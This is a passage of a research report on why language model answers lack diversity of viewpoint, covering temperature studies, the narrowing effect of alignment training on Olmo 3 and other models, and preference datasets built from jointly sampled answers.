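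Differences in the central argument were much larger. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued the same. Others discussed the role of advertisers, differences between cultures, and religious purification.

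The 3.4% figure comes from comparing models with one another, so it does not measure how often a single model repeats itself. Kim and colleagues first reduced each model's several essays on a debate to one representative argument. If Claude had taken a minority position in one essay out of five, the comparison would have left it out. The result is evidence that different companies' models favour the same argument, which makes switching models a less promising way to find a different one.

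Even among essays with the same main argument, the models' essays varied less in their supporting points than people's did. In 16 debates where people and all five models shared a main argument, 41.0% of the people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People more often cited a particular case, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models tended to give general principles and cautious recommendations. The models' essays therefore expressed a narrower range of viewpoints than the table suggests, since it compares only stances.

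Asking a model to write a varied set of essays in one go considerably increased the variety of viewpoints. Between 45% and 82% of the main arguments were unique, depending on the model, and the share supporting the proposition fell to 49.6%, almost the same as for people. But a typical model covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. Together, all five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

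A later selection step may remove any rare arguments that sampling produces. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences. All six tended to rate essays with common arguments higher than those with unusual ones, although one result for human essays was not statistically significant. A system that generates many answers and shows only the highest-scoring one would probably discard much of the variety gained from sampling.

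### Where the findings conflict

| Study | Temperatures | Material | What counts as variety | Effect of raising temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao | 0.7 and 1.0 | Opinion questions | Distance between opinions, number of categories | Almost no change in distance, more categories for four of five models |
| Shur-Ofry and colleagues | 0.3 and 1.0 | Lists of three | Different names | Increase of about 80% to 100% |
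| *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* | 0.2 to 2.0 | Open-ended requests | Answers that are not equivalent | Increase across the range |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.0 with top-p, 2.0 with min-p | Open-ended requests | Distance between answers | Moderate increase |
| *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* | 0 to 2.0 | Conversation without a topic | Distance within and between conversations | No steady increase, near zero at 2.0 for some models |

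Yao's study and the language study both cover temperatures from 0.7 to 1.0, where their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict probably comes from their different measures. A count goes up by one whenever a new kind of answer appears, however rare, while an average distance hardly changes when a few new opinions are added to several hundred familiar ones. When Yao counted categories, the result for most models was in the same direction as the language study's.

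The models also differed in whether they reasoned before answering. Qwen3-8B reasoned at length first, so a higher temperature could change its reasoning before it began the answer. Yao ran the models in ordinary chat mode and switched reasoning off where necessary. Reasoning may therefore increase the effect of temperature, but testing this would require running the same model with and without reasoning.

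The results conflict more sharply at temperature 2.0, where diversity is highest in the language study but close to zero for two models in the conversations. One explanation is that a conversation feeds each garbled message back to the models, so errors accumulate over 200 rounds, whereas a single answer ends before as many accumulate. The classifier in the language study may also have counted some poor answers as new ones. Both could be true, and only checking the quality of the answers at 2.0 would show how much each matters.

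None of these temperature comparisons labels which side a free-text answer takes. The closest substitute covering a wide temperature range is still Jain and colleagues' test of advice and opinion requests, which found only a small increase in the number of views. A five-country study of values in sampled answers addresses the question using preference data. The missing experiment would be cheap, since Yao estimates that running one model on all 100 questions under one condition costs between $0.10 and $5. Repeating that run at temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, with a stance label and a readability check for every answer, would show whether the extra categories of opinion ever include the opposing side.

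## Comparisons of models before and after alignment training

If alignment training has made a stance very rare, decoding methods can do little to produce it. Comparing models before and after training helps to show whether training makes stances this rare, and why.

### How reward training concentrates probability

In one common form of alignment training, developers first train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much people will like an answer. They then adjust the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard solution to this problem:

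p_aligned(y) = p_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / [sum of p_base(z) × exp(β × r(z)) over every possible answer z]

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a model has two possible answers, one for compulsory voting and one against, and the base model gives each a probability of 50%. If the answer in favour gets 1 more unit of reward and β is 5, the odds after training are e^5 to 1, or about 148 to 1. The opposing answer then has a probability of 0.67%, and a user would need about 450 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

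Under the usual assumptions, a reward gap of 1 between two answers means that only 73% of raters prefer the higher-reward answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that if two answers are equally likely before training, the trained model's odds of giving one rather than the other equal the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power β. The paper uses β for the strength of the penalty, which is the reciprocal of β here. The values it describes as typical correspond to a β of 10 to 100 in this report.

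| Raters for and against | Opposing answer at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 45% | 27% | 12% |
| 73% and 27% | 27% | 0.67% | 0.005% |
| 80% and 20% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The model reproduces the raters' division of opinion only at β = 1. These figures describe the ideal end point of training, and a real run may stop well short of it. They also assume that the reward depends on stance. If raters cared only about clarity and both answers were equally clear, training would not change the odds between them.

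Applying temperature to the probabilities of whole answers could reverse the effect in the two-answer example. A temperature of 5 takes the fifth root of the odds, which reduces them from 148 to 1 back to 2.7 to 1. The opposing answer then has a probability of about 27%, the same as the share of raters who preferred it.

Token-level temperature does not necessarily have the same effect, because it also makes unsuitable tokens more likely at every position. If 100,000 other tokens each had a probability of one in a billion at the start of the answer, temperature 5 would raise their combined probability to over 99.9%, and an opening "No" would fall from 0.67% to about 0.02%. Whole-answer temperature also makes improbable texts more likely in a real model, so the 27% depends on there being only two answers. But it never changes which of two answers is more likely, whereas token-level temperature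 can, as Slocum and colleagues point out.

### Olmo 3 at each stage of training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites two earlier comparisons of real models. Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that training on human feedback reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts, and West and Potts (2025) found that base models produced more diverse output than aligned ones. The study itself followed Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. It tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters:

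- The base model.
- Three "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Their training began with about 2.3 million examples written by two other models.
- Three "Instruct" models, which answer directly. They started from the earliest Think model and then learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- Six "RL-Zero" models, which skipped the example answers and went straight from the base model to training on rewards, mostly for maths, code or following instructions.

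Think and Instruct went through the same three training stages: imitating example answers, learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and training on rewards. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The researchers removed the reasoning before scoring, so the results apply only to the final answers.

Semantic diversity, measured by embedding distance, fell from an average of 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for Instruct. Lexical diversity, measured with a length-adjusted count of different word sequences, held steady or rose on most tasks. The Think model's stories used more varied wording than the base model's (a lexical score of 0.80, compared with 0.23) but were much more alike in content (a semantic score of 0.20, compared with 0.54).

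The most relevant task used 500 prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations, to test whether alignment imposes a single perspective on contested topics. The contradiction score in the table comes from an inference classifier. A score of 1 is neutral, and a score above 1 means the answers contradict each other more than they agree.

| Model on PRISM | Semantic diversity | Lexical diversity | Contradiction score |
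|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.408 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Think, after example answers | 0.100 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| Think, finished | 0.091 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| Think, finished, reasoning suppressed | 0.102 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Instruct, after example answers | 0.141 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Instruct, finished | 0.090 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| RL-Zero, range of six models | 0.367 to 0.400 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 1.06 to 1.09 |

The two finished models, Think and Instruct, both lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity on these prompts. That figure probably overstates the loss of viewpoints, because some of the base model's 16 outputs may not answer the question. A judge model preferred Think's answers to the base model's 94% of the time, and Instruct's 91% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred their answers to the base model's only 52% to 63% of the time. No version of Olmo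 combined the base model's variety with the finished models' quality.

The Think model's contradiction score was 1.04, barely above neutral, which means its answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, although their embeddings had moved close together. Even the base model scored only 1.09. Embeddings often place opposing opinions near each other, so the Think model could still have been changing sides between answers. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected real differences of stance or incoherence. The score is also crude because it compares two answers by matching their sentences in order, first with first, second with second, and so on. Nobody labelled the stance of each answer, so the study shows a large loss of variety but not which positions disappeared.

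#### Reasoning, errors and temperature

Writing out the reasoning may narrow the answers by steering them all to the same conclusion. To test this, the researchers gave the Think models an empty reasoning section so that they answered immediately. The paper concludes that this recovered no diversity, which is nearly true for PRISM, where the score rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. But on summaries of Reddit posts, semantic diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, though the summaries also got worse, with a judge preferring them to human-written ones 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%. For contested prompts, at least, the narrowing seems to come from what the model learned rather than from writing out the reasoning.

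Some of the lost variety came from incorrect outputs. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured how much of the loss remained when they counted only correct outputs.

| Task | Narrowing that remained among correct outputs | Narrowing due to fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions | 83% | 17% |
| Maths problems | 57% to 64% | 36% to 43% |
| Short programming problems (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
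| Function-writing problems (HumanEval) | Under 10% | Over 90% |

A fall in diversity on programming tasks may not be a problem, because losing wrong answers is an improvement. Responses to PRISM can't be separated into right and wrong in the same way, because most contested questions have no answer key. Some of the base model's variety there was presumably also worthless, but we can't reliably tell how much from these results.

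The study changed the decoding settings only for the base model. On PRISM, temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.7 gave it a semantic diversity of 0.452 instead of 0.408, a very small difference compared with the effect of training. The experiments therefore did not directly test the researchers' conclusion that decoding cannot make up the loss in aligned models. Studies that varied temperature in aligned models, such as those by Jain and colleagues and by Yao, support this conclusion better because they found little change in the views expressed.

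#### Where the variety went

The reward formula probably explains only a small part of Olmo's loss on PRISM. The Think model lost 75 of its 78 percentage points while learning to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. If nearly all of those examples handle contested questions in the same way, the model will learn to do the same.

The researchers suspect that relying on only two source models made the loss of diversity worse. Averaged over all 15 tasks, the Think model had lost 62% of the base model's diversity after imitation training, and the Instruct model had lost 38%. Instruct had started from the narrowed Think model, so its broader examples must have restored some variety. More varied sources may therefore help, but on PRISM's contested prompts the broader examples restored only about 13% of what the Think model had lost, and training on preferred and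 rejected answers then removed more than that.

### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options, known in advance, that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary flexible, which reflects comfort with uncertainty. The researchers trained 12 copies of each model, one towards each end of six such values.

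They tested GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on questions left out of training. They call it "default collapse" when a model comes to favour one perspective in its ordinary answers, and "steerability loss" when it stops following instructions to adopt the other. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1 after it had learned to imitate answers from one side. The last column shows a later attempt at repair, in which the model learned only to identify the side each answer expressed.

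| Llama-3.1 | Before training | After one-sided training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Identifies the answer that fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free text by default (4 is balanced, 7 is fully on the trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text when told which side to take (7 is full compliance) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

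The starting figure is 50% because it averages over copies trained in opposite directions. The collapse extended to topics absent from training, such as work and family, and to free text, although training used only multiple-choice questions.

Steerability fell much less in free text than in multiple-choice answers. When told to argue against its trained side, the model still scored 5.12 out of 7 at the end of training, though it almost never chose the corresponding multiple-choice option when told to. A multiple-choice test alone would have made the loss of steerability look nearly total. The decline in free text still matters because asking for another view has been far more effective than raising the temperature, and one-sided training can make such requests less reliable.

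The default figures don't show how much a higher temperature could recover the other side, because a question counted towards the 100% whenever the trained side was the more probable option, whether it had 51% of the probability or 99.9%. The researchers didn't compare different sampling temperatures.

#### When the raters disagree

The study also trained Llama-3.1 with reward models based on raters who disagreed. At the strongest setting, the model by default favoured the majority's side about as often when raters split 75 to 25 (93% of questions) as when they were unanimous (92%). When they split 55 to 45, it favoured the majority's side on 70% of questions.

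This fits the formula's prediction that training can turn a moderate majority into near-unanimity, but the values of β are not directly comparable with those in the two-answer example because the reward gaps were smaller. A 75 to 25 split should give a gap of about 1.1, while the reward models, which had very little training, typically produced gaps of 0.03 to 0.26. With a gap of 0.1, β must be 50 to produce odds of 148 to 1, and the strongest setting was 1,000. Many of the trained models also assigned less than half of their next-token probability to the two answer letters, which makes the multiple-choice percentages less reliable.

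A smaller test used American survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposing answers. Before further training, Llama-3.1 took the liberal group's position on 82% of the political questions. Training it towards one group or the other raised its average agreement with that group to 93% and cut the share of questions on which it could be instructed to take either side from 46% to 31%. The effect was weaker than for the cultural values, partly because the model was hard to steer before this training.

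#### Setting a target for each stance

Dierking and colleagues propose a remedy called stance-distribution matching. A developer chooses how often each perspective should appear, such as half the answers for and half against. Training then maximises the usual reward minus a penalty for departing from those shares. One language model identifies prompts that involve the chosen issue, and another rates each answer on a seven-point scale between the two sides.

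For the two-answer example, their formula gives these odds in favour of compulsory voting if the target is an even split:

odds = exp(β × η × reward gap / (β + η))

A smaller η means a stronger penalty for missing the target. With η = 1, β = 5 and a reward gap of 1, the odds are 2.3 to 1, so the opposing answer's share is about 30% instead of 0.67%. Its share never falls below about 27%, however large β becomes.

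In theory, the penalty changes only how often each stance appears, and ordinary reward training still determines which answers are favored within a stance. Splitting one answer into several paraphrases therefore doesn't increase its stance's share, although it would if a temperature above 1 were applied to whole answers.

To save computing, the practical version matches the target across all relevant prompts together rather than on each one. A model could therefore meet an even target by always favouring one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. Sampling any one question repeatedly would then produce no disagreement. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the overall mix of stances closer to the target, but the researchers didn't test whether answers to a single question became more varied.

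### Flattening the distribution during training

Slocum and colleagues try to get the benefits of whole-answer temperature by changing the training itself. The ordinary penalty does two jobs: it keeps the model close to its starting point, and it rewards spreading probability over many answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight. With b as the weight on staying close and a as the weight on spreading out, the best solution for two answers is:

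p(y) is proportional to p_start(y)^(b/a) × s(y)^(1/a)

Here p_start(y) is the probability of answer y before preference training, and s(y) is the share of raters who prefer y. Setting a equal to b gives ordinary preference training. Making a larger than b has the same effect as applying a whole-answer temperature of a/b to the ordinary result, but the trained model can generate text normally.

In their main experiments b was 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10. If raters split 80 to 20 and the two answers start with equal odds, ordinary training would give the minority answer a probability of about 0.0001%. A whole-answer temperature of 2 would raise that to 0.1%, and matching the raters' 20% would take a temperature of 10. The researchers report that quality begins to decline at high values, so a model trained at a temperature low enough to avoid this decline could still strongly under-represent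 a minority view.

#### Stories and non-words

In a demonstration of Soft Preference Learning, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. After ordinary preference training, the model repeatedly gave the doctor the same name, gender and relationship to the patient. Raising the token-level temperature to 1.4 made these details more varied but also produced many non-words. One story began "Dr. Amelia felded her sibling's warm hand" and ended in fragments of code. A version trained with Soft Preference Learning at a whole-answer temperature of 2 gave similar variety with far fewer errors.

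The main test collected 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature sampling in all nine combinations. Adding nucleus sampling, top-k or min-p to the ordinary model narrowed the gap, but Soft Preference Learning still beat all the alternatives in six of the nine. On some diversity measures, the judge model gave lower scores to the most garbled sets of answers, so adding randomness eventually reduced measured diversity too.

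The maths results show how narrow the useful range can be. On difficult school maths problems, with 128 attempts at each, the share of problems with at least one correct answer was:

| Setting | Ordinary training with token-level temperature | Soft Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 48.8% | Same as ordinary training |
| 1.1 | 54.1% | 58.3% |
| 1.2 | 21.7% | 43.1% |

A small increase in temperature produced correct solutions that the ordinary setting had missed, which is a gain in content. Raising the temperature by another 0.1 more than reversed that gain. With min-p sampling added, neither training method was consistently better on difficult problems.

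#### Political stances at temperature 1.4

One of their smaller experiments scored the stance of free-text answers sampled at a high temperature, which most work on open-ended answers does not do. The models wrote 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass quiz, and GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). For the median statement, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 increased the spread of ratings about as much as using Soft Preference Learning at a whole-answer temperature of 2.

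This is evidence that temperature changes more than wording. But the spread of ratings reflects changes of emphasis as well as changes of side. In one published example, the model's answers at temperatures 1.0 and 1.4 both rejected the idea of always supporting one's country, but the judge rated the first answer 2 and the second 1. That difference increases the measured spread without adding an opposing view.

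Broken text may have increased it as well. When asked whether class divides people more than nationality, the model at temperature 1.4 produced a long passage full of run-together words and stray code. One of its few clear sentences called the statement "partially valid". The judge rated the response "strongly agree", and the scale had no option for an unclear answer. The experiment is the best sign so far that temperature can change stances in free text, but it doesn't show how often a readable answer changed sides.

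### When a steady stance is the aim

A developer could reply that a steady stance is a sign that training has worked. Dierking and colleagues accept that alignment training deliberately narrows behaviour to make desirable answers reliable and undesirable ones rare. They also doubt that a model should vary its stance each time it receives the same request. Someone who asks for advice twice has good reason to distrust an assistant that randomly reverses its answer. On a political question, the steady answer may present both sides fairly, and Stray and colleagues found that people across the political divide approve of such answers.

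This is a good argument against seeking variety in every conversation, but it explains the narrowing in Olmo less convincingly. Olmo also lost about 63% of its semantic diversity on story prompts, where few people would want 16 similar stories. That narrowing looks more like a general effect of training than a decision about contested questions.

Training can also give a model a consistent stance that the developer never chose. In Dierking and colleagues' tests, a model trained on the preferences of a group with a 75% majority ended up about as one-sided as a model trained on those of a unanimous group. The developer may have wanted a consistent assistant, but not one that gives everyone the majority's view.

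A developer who wants consistent answers by default also doesn't seem to have to give up the model's ability to present other views on request. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. Their repaired version of Llama-3.1 came close to this. It kept its trained default on 90% of questions and followed instructions to take either side on 95%. But the repair left about 13% of the free-text answers unusable, and similar wording in the training and test prompts may have raised the multiple-choice score.

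## Preference datasets built from sampled answers

Developers collect preference data by showing a person a prompt and two to four answers sampled from one or more models, and asking which answer is best. They repeat this many thousands of times. They can then train a model to imitate the chosen answers (supervised fine-tuning), to favour them over the rejected ones (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), or to write new answers that receive high rewards (reinforcement learning).

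Developers usually sample the answers independently. PRISM recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. In the first turn of each conversation, the answers came from a pool of 21 models at temperature 1. In later turns, they all came from the model whose first answer the person had preferred, so an early choice narrowed what that person saw next.

### Why a missing position cannot be learned

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes a choice between two answers with a simple formula. A list of numbers Φ(y) describes the features of answer y, and a list of weights θ records how much a person cares about each feature. The person picks the first answer if:

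θ · (Φ(y₁) − Φ(y₂)) ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding the results. Suppose there are two features, stance (1 for compulsory voting, −1 against) and clarity. The duty answer has a stance of 1 and a clarity of 0.6, and its rewording has a stance of 1 and a clarity of 0.8. The difference in stance is zero, so the weight on stance has no effect. A committed opponent and a committed supporter who both like clear writing will pick the rewording, and more choices of this kind would not tell them apart. If the liberty answer replaces either answer, the stances differ by 2 and the two people are likely to choose differently.

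A reward model may still partly recover a position that is missing from one set of answers. If an annotator objects to compulsion when judging answers about jury service, the model might infer that she would object to compulsory voting too. It can't do this if the same side is missing from the whole dataset. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) conclude that no training method can recover options that the data never offered.

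Answers that are too similar also make poor training data in general. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that DPO has nothing to learn from when the chosen and rejected answers are nearly the same. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) suggests that near-identical answers may weaken HelpSteer, a public preference dataset.

However, developers who care mainly about quality have some reason to sample similar answers. In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025), a small Gemma model improved more at lower sampling temperatures, down to about 0.9, because the rejected answers were harder to distinguish from the preferred ones. Below that, the two became indistinguishable and training suffered. A temperature chosen this way could produce a dataset that teaches a model to write well but omits whole viewpoints.

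### What people chose and what models wrote

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether sampled answers cover the range that people want. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties and deference to authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice.
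- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders, while self-expression values emphasise autonomy, tolerance, environmental protection and political participation.

The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom". For each one, they selected three answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, two leaning towards opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced. The fourth option was the same model's ordinary answer. About 70% of the prompts used the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest used individualism or gender roles. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and each person chose a favourite answer to each of 20 prompts.

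Each choice scored 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional or survival one. The researchers averaged each person's scores. They also had 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answer the same prompts 20 times at temperature 1, and a GPT-4o judge compared every answer with the balanced one. In all five countries, people's averages were spread around the middle of both scales. The models' averages for English answers almost all fell in the secular-rational and self-expressive region, which contained only 41% of the human scores.

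The main analysis behind that contrast excludes every choice of the most popular option, Llama's ordinary answer. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Including those choices shifts scores towards self-expression, although a sizeable share of people in every country still fall on the survival side.

Dropping them also leaves very few choices per person. An American who judged 20 prompts would have seen about 14 on the two main dimensions. At the average rate, five or six of those choices would remain, or about three per dimension. Averages of three choices would vary widely even if everyone had the same tastes. The models' averages cover many more prompts, so they would cluster more closely in any case. The survey therefore supports the claim that people often want something other than the usual answer better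 than it supports the claim that they divide into stable groups with different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that annotators' choices often express no genuine preference.

### Coverage at different temperatures

Preference data depends on whether a set of four answers includes at least one of a given kind. At temperature 1, averaged over the models, 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival answer. Zhang and colleagues also write that in 60% to 80% of cases, sets of four contained no traditional or survival answer.

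The range of 60% to 80% across individual models probably refers to sets with neither kind of answer, since the averages imply that 85% of sets had no traditional answer, which is above that range. If both averages cover the same prompts, between 55% and 70% of sets had neither kind, depending on how often the two appeared together. The range would be compatible with that.

How much drawing more answers would help depends on how traditional answers are distributed across prompts. If every prompt had the same chance of a traditional answer, 15% coverage would mean a chance of about 4% per answer, and about 23 independent answers would raise coverage to 60%. If a model always gave a traditional answer to 15% of prompts and never to the others, coverage would stay at 15% however many answers it wrote. The actual distribution is presumably somewhere between these two cases.

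The true coverage may also be lower than reported. The judge agreed with the labels on the English answers about 80% of the time for the traditional dimension and 89% for the survival dimension. If it wrongly called 4% of answers traditional, about 15% of sets would seem to contain a traditional answer even if none did.

The study reports no consistent relation between temperature and the values covered, but its test of this is weak. The main text gives the lower temperatures as 0 and 0.5, while the appendix gives 0 and 0.1. The supporting charts show each model's average score, which can stay the same while individual answers spread out in both directions. Four answers at temperature 0 would normally be identical, so we would expect some increase in coverage at temperature 1. The charts do show that the models kept the same overall leaning. The study tested no temperatures above 1.

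*Macro* (2026) used higher temperatures to generate preference data, but for a different task. Models rewrote short texts to change their predicted topic, and the researchers built training pairs from ten attempts at each text. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.1 and then 1.5 made the attempts steadily more distinct, but the share that changed the prediction moved by at most a few percentage points, in no consistent direction. The task doesn't involve opinions, but the result shows that answers can become more varied without any more of them achieving a particular change.

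Changing the language had a clearer effect on values than changing the temperature. Some of the 21 models moved towards survival and traditional values when answering in Hindi. When asked to write an introduction to a paper about Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-8B emphasised inclusivity and civic engagement in English, and free access and saving time in Hindi.

### Writing the answers together

Zhang and colleagues propose generating the answers with negatively correlated sampling. Their version needs only a short instruction, which begins "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and then explains how to separate the responses. The model writes all four in a single text, so the probabilities for the fourth answer depend on the first three.

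Average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentions neither. These rises are too large to be explained by judging errors at the rate in the earlier example. The instruction makes two changes: it asks for diverse values, and it has the model write the answers together. Yao found that a similar request did little in separate conversations, which suggests that writing the answers together matters a good deal.

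The improvement was uneven. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's four independent answers all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Its four joint answers included one that suggested working for five minutes first and another that praised slowing down. Qwen2.5-72B's four joint answers were worded differently but took nearly the same attitude: all agreed to chat and treated a break as a good thing.

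The method in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* applies negative correlation only when choosing among answers that have already been generated, whereas an instruction can make a rare view likely enough to be generated.

### What models learned from each kind of set

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the extra coverage helps training. They used the opening prompts of PRISM conversations, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, to build three datasets. The first contained independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B, the second contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third contained joint answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

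A GPT-4o judge then served as the annotator. It always chose the answer closest to one of the four values, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices. The same judge compared the trained models' answers with those of the untrained ones. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect on that value.

The table gives the lowest and highest win rates for the two models under supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO.

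| Value that the judge preferred | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

The paper summarises these results as a jump from close to chance to around 70% to 90%. That is fair for traditional and survival values, which matter most here because independent sampling rarely produced them. The gain for secular-rational values was smaller. Results with 21 models were also sometimes better than chance, with win rates of at least 60% for survival values in every case. Having one model write its answers together helped much more than using several models, which helped a little.

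Giving a model ten chosen answers as examples, without training it, worked less reliably. With Llama-3.1-8B and survival values, joint answers produced a win rate of 43%, below the 49% from the original PRISM answers. This was the only one of 32 combinations of value, method and model in which the joint answers did not do better.

When the four answers expressed a value equally, the judge had no basis for choosing among them, and the procedure picked a winner arbitrarily. Training on many such choices is training on noise, which explains the near-chance results.

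#### How far to trust the comparison

Using GPT-4o both to label the data and to grade the results is less circular than it seems, because the experiment tests whether a model can learn a judge's preferences from a given set of answers. GPT-4o can be that judge even if its idea of traditional values is unusual. On 120 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, it scored 85.8% for the traditional dimension and 78.3% for the survival dimension.

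The bigger concern is that the models may have learned to imitate phrases that announce a viewpoint. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, given joint answers as examples of secular-rational values, was asked whether organic food is better than genetically modified food. It began "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and called itself a critical thinker, but still left the decision to the reader's "personal preference and values". A judge could reward such announcements even when the position hardly changed. The researchers later told the model to leave out such phrases when they generated answers for their own dataset.

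The reinforcement learning results are also hard to compare directly. Models trained on independent samples tended to collapse into refusals, so the researchers usually gave them a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, which would push their win rates towards 50%. But joint answers also did better where the penalties were equal. For traditional values, the smaller Llama's win rate was 83% with joint answers and 51% with independent samples from one model. The larger Llama's was 79% with joint answers and 62% with independent samples. Joint answers also did better with DPO.

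Neither dimension measures an answer's stance on a particular question. An answer about public speaking might count as traditional because it mentions family, and survival values combine concern for economic security with distrust of outsiders, two things many people would separate. The results therefore concern the values in a viewpoint more than the position it takes. Zhang and colleagues accept that the dimensions leave out much of what people disagree about. They consider their negative result stronger than their positive one, because a dataset that can't capture even these broad differences is unlikely to capture finer ones.

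### Does anyone hold these views?

An instruction to represent diverse values could produce positions that no one holds. Wu and Bodhwani separate two measures for this reason:

coverage = positions that the model gives and people hold / positions that people hold

validity = positions that the model gives and people hold / positions that the model gives

If people hold five positions on compulsory voting, and four answers express three of those positions and one invented one, coverage is 60% (three of five) and validity is 75% (three of four). Rewordings of the same position count once. The five-country study measures a form of coverage but has no equivalent of validity for its joint answers.

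The survey offers some reassurance. Llama wrote the three selected answers in response to a similar request for different perspectives, and people picked one of them in 39% of American choices and 65% of Indian ones. But the researchers had selected those answers by hand for being distinct and plausible, and people can pick the best of four answers without agreeing with it. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, 2026) describes an automated measure of how well models represent a range of viewpoints. The measure's rankings correlate at 0.88 with those based on human judgments, so a similar measure might serve as an independent check on sampled sets.

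People can also describe what they want in their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 free-text answers from PRISM's participants. Some participants wanted models to behave like humans and others objected. They also disagreed about safety restrictions. Asking people to choose between two equally humanlike answers would not reveal the first disagreement.

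### Community Alignment and later datasets

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It had almost 200,000 comparisons before a second round of collection in autumn 2025. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers.

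Llama-3.3-70B wrote every answer. Annotators saw three joint answers and one ordinary answer in the first turn of a conversation, and four joint answers in each later turn. The researchers deliberately kept politics out of the preset prompts, but annotators also wrote their own prompts, which could be about politics or religion. All annotators needed some English, which the researchers acknowledge may have excluded people with less education.

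The dataset records only which of the four answers a person liked best. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that the other three therefore cannot be ranked, whereas PRISM has a score from 1 to 100 for every answer. In the voting example, if an opponent picked the liberty answer, the data would not show whether she finds the legitimacy argument more reasonable than the duty argument. *Hidden Consensus* warns that training on varied data can still produce a single outlook if it reduces several acceptable answers to one winner.

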